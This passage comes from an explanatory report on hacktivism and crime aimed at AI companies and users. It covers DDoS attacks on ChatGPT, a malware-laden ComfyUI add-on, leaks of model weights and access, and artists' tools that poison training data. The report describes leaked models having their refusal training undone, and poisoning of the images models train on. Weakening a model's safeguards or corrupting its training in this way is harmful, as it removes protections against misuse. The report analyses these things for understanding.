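The group's leaders also asked victims for money. In a June 2023 post, the group offered, for $1 million, to stop attacking Microsoft and teach its staff how to defend themselves. The following month it flooded Archive of Our Own, a non-profit library of fan fiction, and offered to negotiate a price for stopping. In March 2024 it announced "a deal" with a telecoms company in Bahrain whose network it claimed to have kept offline for more than 48 hours.

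Officials and analysts disagree about how much ideology motivated the group. US attorney Martin Estrada said it held a "Sudanese nationalist ideology", according to CBS News. CrowdStrike thought that its leaders mainly wanted notoriety and that religion or nationalism often masked this motive, CyberScoop reports. Krebs on Security, summarising the FBI's complaint, describes the famous attacks as advertisements for the rental business.

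The group's political posts are too frequent and specific to dismiss. When it attacked the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles in February 2024, it called the attack retaliation for the bombing of hospitals in Gaza. It was also hostile to Kenya and Chad over their supposed treatment of Sudan, which a group that only wanted customers would have had little reason to care about. Attacking ChatGPT served both its political and commercial aims, because a more famous target brought more publicity to the cause and the tool.

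### From a Russian front to two brothers

In 2023 many analysts believed that Anonymous Sudan was a front for the Russian state. The CyberWire called it a Kremlin front, and *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* described the attack on ChatGPT as apparently tied to the Kremlin. The suspicion was reasonable, because the group claimed an affiliation with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacktivist collective, and posted some of its claims in Russian. CrowdStrike says the group's odd mix of political targets, large technology companies and Russian allies encouraged doubts about its origins.

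In October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer. Peterson had already rejected the theory that the group was Russian, concluding that people based in Sudan led it, although it sometimes appeared to act together with Killnet.

Some of the Russian connections may have a simpler explanation, which is that the group was small and new and wanted a bigger audience. The indictment alleges that after the group attacked the websites of Dutch airports in January 2023, Ahmed Omer asked another Telegram user whether he ran a channel called Anonymous Russia and could share the announcement.

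Prosecutors had far better evidence than the analysts of 2023, who could see little more than the group's posts, allies and targets. PayPal, which had been attacked, identified accounts that it believed the attackers used, and the email addresses linked to them led Peterson to Ahmed Omer. The tool's server also recorded attacks, and Peterson matched many of those launched from the administrator's account to boasts on Telegram. His own test attacks were in the same database, which suggested that its records were accurate. According to the affidavit, Ahmed Omer admitted in an interview that he helped run both the tool and the group.

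Prosecutors in the same federal district later brought the charges alleging that the Russian state backed CARR and NoName057(16). Their willingness to accuse Russia when they thought the evidence was there makes their conclusion about Anonymous Sudan more believable.

The indictment charges both brothers with conspiracy. It also charges Ahmed Omer with three counts of damaging computers at Microsoft, Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai. The attacks on OpenAI appear only in the conspiracy charge. Krebs on Security reported in October 2024 that the brothers had been in custody since March at a location the government would not disclose. If an American court convicted them, Alaa Omer would face up to five years in prison, while Ahmed Omer could face life because prosecutors allege that he tried to cause deaths. The case does not appear to have gone to trial since, and the allegations remain unproven.

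### Little downtime, a lot of attention

A 90-minute outage takes up about 0.017% of a year, and the 40 minutes in December come to less than 0.008%. Even if ChatGPT had been completely unavailable throughout the 25 hours of intermittent trouble in November, the loss would have been about 0.3% of the year.

In December 2024, a new monitoring system OpenAI had installed left the company's services degraded or unavailable for four hours and 22 minutes, according to the times given in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. That is more than six times as long as the outage Anonymous Sudan claimed in December 2023.

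Attacks can also do harm that downtime doesn't measure. Microsoft and PayPal each told Peterson that attacks had cost them millions of dollars, partly in staff time. The Cedars-Sinai attack forced the hospital to send emergency patients elsewhere for several hours. A chatbot outage that long would mostly be a nuisance today, but it would be much more serious for a clinic or an emergency service that came to depend on the model and had no substitute.

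The outages drew far more attention than their length warranted. Bloomberg, CNN and Axios all covered the outages or the group's claims, and its Telegram channels had as many as 80,000 subscribers at times. News that the group had apparently taken down the world's most famous chatbot was free advertising for the tool it rented out at $100 a day.

### How to test a claim

Downdetector, which collects user complaints, and Check Host, which tests whether a site responds, can establish that a service failed but not why. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023) used both to confirm the November outages. Anonymous Sudan regularly attached Check Host reports to its posts as proof of its attacks, but anyone who notices an outage can do the same within minutes. In March 2024 the group included a screenshot of Facebook's services failing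 among its boasts, and Peterson later heard secondhand that the problem was internal.

An attacker may prompt even the independent confirmation of an outage. After an attack on an internet provider in Chad in January 2024, a member of Anonymous Sudan allegedly wrote to NetBlocks, a company that monitors internet connections, asking it to check for disruption. NetBlocks confirmed that the provider had lost its connection, but its measurement couldn't identify the attacker. The member then wrote again, posing as a journalist, to say that Anonymous Sudan was responsible.

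A provider's account is more useful than an attacker's claim because the provider can see its traffic, though a company may prefer to blame an attacker rather than admit a mistake. A threat posted before an attack is also better evidence than a boast posted afterwards. The attacker's records are the best evidence, but they rarely become available before an arrest.

In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had suddenly become popular worldwide, restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. XLab, an outside security laboratory in China, also reported seeing networks of hijacked devices flood DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek named no culprit, so there is no basis for calling the attack ideological.

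On 10 March the social network X, where many people used Grok, suffered repeated outages. Dark Storm Team, a pro-Palestinian group that has also advertised itself for hire, claimed responsibility. Musk, who owned X, confirmed a massive cyberattack but pointed to IP addresses in the Ukraine area. Such addresses are weak evidence of who is behind a flood, because attackers often route traffic through other people's machines. The attack looks real, but it is uncertain whether Dark Storm took part or whether anyone was targeting Grok.

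ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users on 18 November, when Cloudflare's network failed. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a very large DDoS attack, then traced the failure to a change they had made to one of their own databases. If a group had claimed responsibility in the first hour, it could have cited failed connection tests and simultaneous problems at two rival AI companies as evidence, and Cloudflare's engineers might have believed it for a while.

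## Breaking in and publishing what is found

A hack-and-leak, in which attackers break in and publish the files they find, can hurt a company for years because nobody can recall files that strangers have already downloaded. A flood of traffic, by contrast, does no more harm once the attacker stops.

### The four stages

The attacker first needs a way in. This is often just a working password, which may come from a careless employee, an outside supplier or a malicious program on someone's home computer.

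Once inside, an intruder rarely knows in advance which files matter and may lose access at any moment, so it makes sense to copy everything within reach. The copied files can also provide further access. *Swiss Hacker indicted for conspiracy, wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, describes a 2021 case in which the defendant allegedly copied companies' source code, which sometimes contained passwords and access keys, and used those to get further into their networks.

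The attacker then publishes the material directly or through someone else. Some hacktivists give the files to journalists or to Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a non-profit that hosts leaked data. The publisher of a leak may therefore have had no part in the break-in.

Finally, the attacker has to tell the public how to interpret the leak. Few people will search through a terabyte of office chat, so the attacker's short statement about who did wrong and why they deserved exposure shapes most of the coverage. The HBGary Federal intruders had little to explain because the emails they took included plans to discredit WikiLeaks. In other cases, genuine files come with a false statement, so the two are worth checking separately.

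### Why AI hobbyists were easy to reach

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator that people can run on a home computer. Many users control it through ComfyUI, a free program they can extend with add-ons written by other users. An add-on is ordinary software, so it can usually read whatever its user can read, including saved passwords. It may also install other code packages, which few hobbyists inspect. In 2024 anyone could post an add-on on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without approval from ComfyUI's developers.

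One add-on, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, was advertised as a way to connect ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) confirmed that it stole browser passwords, card details and browsing history, and that it could also take cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code was inside fake copies of software packages from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a user would expect such an add-on to install. ComfyUI itself remained secure. A Reddit user exposed the theft after noticing a wave of login attempts on their accounts.

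### NullBulge and the Disney leak

The add-on's GitHub page soon displayed a notice that the "NullBulge Group" had compromised it. The group said it believed that "AI-generated artwork is detrimental to the creative industry and should be discouraged", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. In the notice, the group also scolded the add-on's maker for releasing AI tools from a poorly secured account.

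NullBulge was really Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a man in his twenties from Santa Clarita, California. According to his plea agreement, summarised in *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California), in early 2024 he posted a program on GitHub and other sites that he passed off as a tool for making AI art. A malicious file in the program gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it. Prosecutors don't name the program, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* connects the case to the ComfyUI attack.

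A Disney employee downloaded the file on a personal computer in April or May 2024. Kramer got into an online account where the employee kept home and work passwords, and used them to enter Slack, which Disney used for internal messaging. In May he copied about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of channels.

In July he contacted the employee by email and Discord, posing as a member of a Russia-based hacktivist group. He threatened to publish Disney's data and the employee's personal information. The employee didn't respond, and on 12 July Kramer released the Slack files along with the employee's bank and medical information. The leak allegedly contained 44 million messages, according to the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2024) reported that it included unreleased projects, code and login details.

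NullBulge also claimed that the employee had helped from the inside. The employee said he was an unwitting victim, and his siblings told reporters that he had downloaded an AI image tool to have fun with the children, KEYT reports. Kramer admitted that he got in by deceiving the employee, which supports the employee's account.

Kramer admitted that at least two other people had downloaded the file and that he had accessed their computers too. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to accessing a computer and obtaining information, and to threatening to damage a protected computer. Each count carried up to five years in prison. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 months, MyNewsLA reports.

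### Was NullBulge really defending artists?

The guilty plea establishes who was behind the persona but not what he thought about AI. When prosecutors announced the plea, they described threats but did not mention a ransom demand or say whether he cared about artists.

SentinelLABS's *NullBulge*, published by the security firm SentinelOne in July 2024, found that the supposed group had been selling stolen login data on a criminal forum. It had also sold stolen keys to OpenAI's service, which let buyers use the company's models at someone else's expense. Someone who wanted to discourage AI art would have had little reason to help strangers use AI.

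NullBulge also distributed ransomware, some of it through add-ons for BeamNG, a driving game unrelated to AI art. SentinelLABS concluded that NullBulge's activities were financially focused and called it a "low-sophistication actor" using widely available malware. The charges did not cover the sales or the ransomware, so no court has tested these findings.

Even NullBulge's claim that it took over an innocent developer's account in the ComfyUI add-on attack looks invented. SentinelLABS found that the add-on's page had never held a harmless version of the software, and thought NullBulge probably controlled the developer's identity as well, though it could not confirm this. Kramer later admitted posting a malicious art program himself, which fits that suspicion.

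His choice of victims is weak evidence of hostility to AI, because criminals with no stated cause use the same bait. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has investigated a campaign that spread malware through fake AI video generators, which it promoted with thousands of adverts that reached millions of people. Researchers have linked Fin7, a Russian crime group, to sites that claimed to use AI to undress people in photographs but stole passwords, according to 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front*.

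Kramer may still have disliked AI art, since people can profit from a belief they hold, but money or notoriety explains much more of what he did. His leak also exposed unreleased work at a company that employs many artists. Artists who lawfully alter their own pictures to spoil AI training had no part in the scheme.

Pretending to have a cause helped him, at least briefly. 404 Media's first headline described the password thefts as a protest against "art theft", which sounds far more sympathetic than burglary. The invented Russian group also directed suspicion away from a lone Californian.

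### Verkada: a motive that matched the conduct

The 2021 intrusion at Verkada, a Californian company that sells internet-connected security cameras, is a better example of an ideologically motivated hack-and-leak. The hacker who claimed credit, maia arson crimew, was then a 21-year-old in Lucerne known as Tillie Kottmann. She belonged to a small group that had found the login for a "Super Admin" account exposed on the internet.

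The account gave access to all of Verkada's cameras. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, put the number at more than 150,000, including cameras in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada said there was no evidence that the intruder had actually viewed any cameras beyond some belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*.

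Crimew contacted a journalist soon after getting into Verkada's systems, though she could have watched quietly for weeks. Verkada cut off her access once it heard from the press. Her reasons included freedom of information, opposition to intellectual property and "a huge dose of anti-capitalism, a hint of anarchism", as Turton and Gretler report in *In Switzerland, police raided Verkada hacker’s house for an offense* (2021). She also said it was too much fun not to do.

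Those reasons match what she did before and afterwards. She had already published source code and documents from Intel and Nissan, and in 2023 she revealed that an airline had left a copy of the US government's No Fly List on an unsecured server. She has given similar explanations for years, under names the police knew, despite the legal risk. Kramer, by contrast, combined a cause with a side business in stolen passwords.

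An intrusion can do harm even when the attacker is sincere. Patients in a clinic had not agreed to let crimew, an anarchist, look through the camera, whatever she thought of the company that installed it. "Wrapping oneself in an allegedly altruistic motive does not remove the criminal stench," said Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle. Gorman's office alleged that crimew courted journalists partly to recruit others and build her reputation.

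The criminal case against crimew concerned other hacks. Swiss police searched her flat on 12 March 2021, days after the Verkada intrusion, but their warrant was for an alleged hack from the previous year. A Seattle grand jury indicted her on 18 March for conspiracy, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. It alleged that she and others had hacked dozens of companies and public bodies since 2019 and had posted data from more than 100 organisations.

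Switzerland does not extradite its citizens against their will, and the US Justice Department said it would not proceed unless crimew was in the United States with a lawyer. No trial appears to have followed, so the charges remain unproven. She has said travelling to some countries would be risky for her.

In 2024 Verkada settled a federal complaint alleging that it had not required strong passwords or properly encrypted customers' data. The settlement required a new security programme with outside assessments. Verkada also paid a $2.95 million penalty for unlawful marketing emails, which were unrelated to the break-in.

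### Political intrusions in 2026

The most relevant recent case affected AI and defence companies through one of their customers. On 1 March 2026, a self-described hacktivist group called Department of Peace published records that it said came from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The records covered contracts with the department, including its deportation agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The companies listed included Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, according to TechRepublic's *Hacktivists Claim DHS Breach, Leak 6,600+ ICE Contractor Records*. DHS had not confirmed the breach at that point.

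The group gave an explicitly political reason. In a statement quoted in *Why hack the DHS?*, it said that the department "is killing us" and that "people deserve to know which companies support them". It also punned on the surnames of Alex Pretti and Renée Good, whom federal immigration agents had killed in Minneapolis. The material fits the aim of exposing companies that support the department, since it lists 6,681 organisations and their dealings with it. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone broke into Palantir or Anduril. A hacktivist can therefore expose a company's government contracts by attacking the agency that signed them, even if the company's own security is excellent.

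The statement uses "I", as Cyber Daily's *Hacktivists claim breach of DHS, ICE data allegedly leaked* (2026) also shows, so the "group" may be one person. Check Point Research has tried to identify who is behind hacktivist names by comparing the language of thousands of their public messages. This method could link one persona to another, but it can't show whether the writer is sincere.

A second release did more to endanger individuals than the March leak, which was about institutions and the public money they received. On 28 October 2026, crimew and DDoSecrets published a searchable database of more than 40,000 DHS employees, some of whom worked undercover. It included phone numbers and email addresses, which made it easier for anyone to find and threaten particular people. Crimew said the information came from Department of Peace, and DHS said it was aware of a potential breach.

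Crimew had also leaked the guest list for a retreat held by Dialog, a private discussion forum co-founded by Peter Thiel, in June. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, so the leak embarrassed people close to the surveillance industry, though it did not involve breaking into a surveillance company's systems.

### Breaches for money

By contrast, investigators for the AI company Fireworks attributed a break-in there to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, as Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered the intrusion on 6 October 2026. The group took account and billing information, along with digital keys that give people or programs access to other systems.

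Later that month, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own computing job and gained access to invoices, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks attributed this breach to cybercriminals too. Notion, which makes workplace software, warned some of its customers that the breaches had affected them.

Fireworks considers its breaches part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models. They can resell the access and leave the victim with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. NullBulge's sale of OpenAI keys in 2024 was a small, early example of the same trade.

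These thieves don't need a manifesto, and publicity would only prompt the victim to cancel the stolen keys. Fireworks' customers learned of the theft from the companies involved, whereas Disney's staff could watch NullBulge count down to the leak.

Ideology appears to motivate very few breaches of AI companies, though nobody seems to publish a count by motive. Apart from leaks of model weights, none of the intrusions described here is a confirmed case of hacktivists breaking into an AI developer and publishing its files. NullBulge stole from AI users and a film company, and Department of Peace claimed to have hacked a government department. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, but it was a security firm working under a bounty programme.

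The motives behind some break-ins remain unknown. In early 2023 an intruder copied details of staff discussions from an internal OpenAI forum. No public leak followed, and the press first reported the breach in July 2024. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, who could have acted out of ideology, for gain or out of curiosity.

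Thefts of data probably go unreported more often than hack-and-leaks. A company may keep quiet about stolen data if no law requires it to disclose the theft, but a hacktivist who wants to embarrass an AI company has to publish the files. Hacktivists may have tried and failed without anyone outside the companies knowing, but a successful leak from a major AI developer would be hard to miss.

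## Leaking models and access to them

Most of the best-known leaks of AI models began with someone who already had permission to use the model. Developers often share a new model with a few researchers, testers or customers before a wider release. If they share the weights, each recipient has a complete copy and can post it online or pass on the download link. Leakers have spread such copies through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Because no central server holds the file, the developer can't stop the sharing by asking one host to remove it.

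Whoever gets a copy of a model avoids nearly all the cost of making it. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Leaking access does less lasting damage than leaking the model, because the model stays on the provider's machines. The leaker shares a password or access key that lets strangers send requests to the model. The provider can cancel the key as soon as it notices, and the strangers keep only the answers they have already received. Those answers can be valuable in bulk, since a rival can train its own model on them. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of copying Claude's abilities through networks of accounts, but the alleged motive is commercial.

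### From NovelAI to Sora

NovelAI, a subscription service, began selling AI-generated anime pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and published the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Nobody has publicly established who the hackers were or why they did it. Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, sent takedown notices to GitHub and complained in one that it had twice caught the same user distributing its model and code.

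Takedowns could not remove the copies that hobbyists had already merged into other models. Merging two image models can be as simple as averaging their weights, and the result has no label listing the source models. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, someone asked the maker of a merged model whether its base was the leaked NovelAI model or a merge containing it. The maker said the leaked model might be in there but had forgotten which models they had used. In August 2024 NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model, as *nai-anime-v1-full*, for research and personal use.

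The leak of Meta's LLaMA was more important. Meta announced this family of language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a big technology company's private model had leaked to the public. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save bandwidth, and attached the researchers' application form. Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the application process. It also noted that the leaker had left in an identifying code that Meta could use to trace the copy.

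Shawn Presser, a research scientist who posts on GitHub as shawwn, found that the leaked material included a private Meta link that still worked, and published a faster way to download the models. Meta disabled the link within hours, so Presser hosted a copy elsewhere.

Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's page, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 pages derived from it. By then the model had been circulating for more than two weeks. One user had reported on 5 March that the largest version ran on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour.

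In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. It performed so well that hobbyists suspected the French company Mistral of leaking its own work. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported. The employee had released a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. It still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one test, according to The Decoder, a news site.

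Mistral responded so mildly that a user in the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)* thought the company didn't seem to care. The same user defended Miqu's presence on the site by appealing to "open access to knowledge" and the democratisation of AI. But this is a downloader's argument, and the employee who leaked the model has made no known statement.

On 26 November 2024, artists who were unpaid testers of OpenAI's unreleased video generator Sora opened it to the public through a page on Hugging Face. They explained why in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", which accused OpenAI of exploiting them (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). They said the company had recruited them for publicity, which they called "artist washing". They also said they were not against AI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited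 as Beta Testers*.

OpenAI cut off the page's access after about three hours. It said that participation was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback or use the tool, though they did have to keep confidential details private. It also appears to have suspended every early tester, including those not involved in the protest, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The weights never left OpenAI, so the public could keep only the videos it had made.

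### Leaks since 2025

By March 2025 someone had posted version 1.0 of Illustrious, another anime image model, ahead of its official open release. In *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series*, the developer, AngelBottomless, pleaded with users to stop, saying the company already planned to publish its models and that an earlier leak had delayed this by several months. One user answered, "Downloaded, cry about it". A reply signed "Liberata Team" recommended treating the leak as a stress test. Another user pointed out that the developer had taken its training pictures without permission, a grievance many artists share. Some users sided with the developer, and one said it was wrong to use morality to force people to give away their work.

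Anthropic had two very different leaks in 2026. In March it accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. 9to5Google reported that the code spread to thousands of people but did not seem to include any model data. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging.

The second leak gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A small group on a private Discord channel got in through a contractor's systems on the day of the launch, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had found no sign that its core systems were affected. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used Mythos since the launch, though not for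 cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic could cut off this kind of access once it found the leak, but a hostile group might use the model for weeks before then.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos. If each of 2,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%.

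### Belief, curiosity or carelessness

| Leak | What got out | What is known about the motive |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and code | Nothing reliable |
| LLaMA, first leaker, 2023 | Weights | No statement; the jibe at Meta's form hints at resentment of restricted access |
| LLaMA, Presser's copy, 2023 | Weights | Curiosity and belief, both by Presser's own account |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral |
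| Sora, 2024 | Access | Belief, in a signed letter |
| Illustrious, 2025 | Weights | Unknown; some downloaders resented having to pay |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | None; Anthropic made a mistake |
| Mythos, 2026 | Access | Probably curiosity |

Only Presser and the Sora artists clearly acted on belief, and both put their names to what they did. Elwes, Akten and colleagues (2024) list more than a dozen signatories on the Sora protest's page, though they also credit an "anonymous hacktivist" with helping to organise it. Of the leaks here, theirs most resembles civil disobedience, because it was open and harmed nobody physically. By contrast, Fortune (2026) described the members of the Mythos group as "info-seekers", and nothing in the reports suggests they had a cause.

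Of the leaks, those of model weights matter most in the long run, but they have the weakest evidence of an ideological motive. Presser only copied a model that someone else had leaked, and none of the people who first released weights in these cases is known to have published a manifesto.

### The case for open access

The best-known manifesto for this kind of act, Swartz's *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), is about academic papers. Swartz argued that publishers were locking up humanity's scientific heritage, and that students, librarians and scientists with access had a duty to share it with everyone else. He rejected any comparison with theft because copying an article does not deprive its owner of it. He called laws against such sharing unjust and recommended open civil disobedience.

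Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and activist, later used MIT's network to download a huge number of articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals. Federal prosecutors wanted to use the manifesto as evidence that he meant to publish them. Wikipedia's article *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* says the text seems to have come from a meeting of librarians, and that the two sides disputed how far it reflected Swartz's views years later. Swartz died by suicide in 2013, before any trial, and the articles were never released. Other supporters of open access thought breaking the law damaged their cause.

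The argument carries over quite well to AI models in one respect, because developers trained many of them on other people's writing and pictures, and a leaker can say that the public is only getting back what it contributed. It carries over less well in others. Publishers didn't pay scientists to write the papers they charged for, whereas a developer pays for the computing that turns raw data into a model. A journal article also mostly informs its reader, while a model can do work for whoever runs it, including work that person couldn't do alone.

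Presser made a narrower case in 2023. Presser wrote that individuals should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers, then considered the objection that nobody would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, and answered, "No, but we're not there yet." Presser thought AI might become that dangerous within ten years. On this view, whether a leak is acceptable depends on what the model can do, so someone who approved of the LLaMA leak could oppose leaking a much stronger model today without contradiction.

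### The case against

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), made the fullest early criticism in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that June. They accepted that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws, and that a few companies might dominate AI without them. But they argued that a company that keeps control of its model can update it and respond to abuse, while a released model will always be available to criminals.

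A developer can filter what users send and receive, close the accounts of people who misuse its model, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model leaks, only the training carries over to the copy, and whoever has the copy can undo much of it with further training. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix its own version but not the leaked copies.

The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT and found that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This is a better criticism of Meta than of the leaker, because LLaMA had few safeguards that a leak could remove. The senators largely agreed, saying Meta should have known that the model would spread. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI, and that Zuckerberg told staff Meta remained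 committed to open science.

The leak of Stable Diffusion, an image model, is a more concrete example of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly leaked on 4chan in August 2022, before its planned public release, and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The developer then released the model openly anyway, so the leak let the abuse start earlier but probably did not cause most of it.

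### What followed the leaks

The worst predictions about LLaMA have not come true, as far as anyone can tell. Presser had predicted that it would cause no widespread harm, just as GPT-2, an earlier model that people had called dangerous, had caused none. Three months after the leak, the senators' examples of its use were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong answers. But nobody monitors what people do with a model on their own computers, so the public record would miss a good deal of fraud and harassment.

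Supporters of openness can point out that within days of the leak, programmers had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops, and hobbyists without a university post could study and modify a strong language model for the first time. But approved researchers could have done much of this work without a leak. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including most businesses, so the leak gave the public a head start of perhaps four months. That limits how much good or harm it can have done.

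Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the NovelAI leak, which gave Chinese artists a free tool that few of them could have used before. They collected 197,068 records from a site where customers commission pictures and compared the market for anime characters, which the model could draw, with the market for wallpapers, which it could not. They report that the leak cut average prices by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and increased revenue by 56%. These figures appear to be changes in logarithms, because an ordinary 64% fall in price and 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. If so, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

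Artists who had joined the site before the leak received 97% of the orders placed after it, so newcomers with the free tool did not replace them. But artists earned much less per picture, and the data end about four months after the leak. A lawful release of the same model would presumably have had the same effects, so the results are better evidence about the effects of open models than about the effects of stealing closed ones.

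Leaks can also make developers less open, though not always. AngelBottomless says this happened with Illustrious, and the senators suggested that Meta might let researchers use a model on Meta's own machines without giving them the weights. Meta instead made the weights of Llama 2 more widely available.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. This weakens the case for leaking, because people who want a powerful model to study or modify can soon get a similar one legally. It also means a leak would deprive the public of only a few months of protection. Those months could still matter a great deal for a model such as Mythos, which Anthropic restricted so that companies could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. A leak of the weights would have permanently ended that head start.

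### Why conviction is hard to screen for

RAND rates insiders as the same level of threat as a well-funded criminal group, and those who act on their beliefs are especially hard to spot in advance. Employers usually look for debts, unexplained money, a criminal record or suspicious foreign contacts, and these insiders may have none of them. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning both passed the US government's vetting for classified work, which is much more intrusive than a private company's.

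Asking staff about their beliefs would not help much to identify leakers, since many AI researchers favour open publication and very few of them would steal a model. Suppose that 1,000 people have access to a model's weights and two of them would leak them. A test that caught both but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 52 people, 50 of them innocent. The company would also lose good staff and teach the rest to keep their opinions to themselves. Beliefs can also change, and someone who was content when hired may lose faith in the company after a safety dispute or a military contract.

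Watermarks and personal download links can identify a leaker, but they won't deter someone willing to be caught, such as the Sora artists, who signed their names.

None of the leaks in the table is a confirmed case of an AI developer's own employee deliberately releasing a model. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, volunteer testers leaked access to Sora, and the Mythos group got in through a contractor. Even perfect vetting of its own staff would not protect a developer from leaks like these. Keeping the weights on its own machines and giving outsiders only access helps more, because the developer can then end a leak, as OpenAI did with Sora within hours.

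### Leaking and whistleblowing

An employee who believes that secrecy is wrong may see little difference between leaking weights and whistleblowing, but the law treats them very differently.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing a protected employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

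Posting weights on 4chan meets none of these conditions. A message board has no authority to make a developer fix a problem, and weights are weaker evidence of misconduct than a test result that managers ignored. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including theft by insiders. Under the law, taking weights without permission is a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury.

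SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not have helped the Sora testers, who were volunteers complaining about unpaid work. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists. An employee who gave a newspaper proof of a hidden danger would be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but would have to rely on other laws for protection. Documents alone would usually be enough to prove the danger, and publishing the model as well would make it available to everyone.

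## Altering images to spoil AI training

Most artists lack the access to OpenAI's technology that the testers who opened Sora to the public had, but they can alter their own pictures. Since 2023, many have done this before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures learns something false. The best-known tools for this are Glaze and Nightshade, free programs by Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago. They designed Glaze to stop people from copying an individual artist's style, and Nightshade to corrupt models whose developers take pictures without permission.

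### Why artists turned to software

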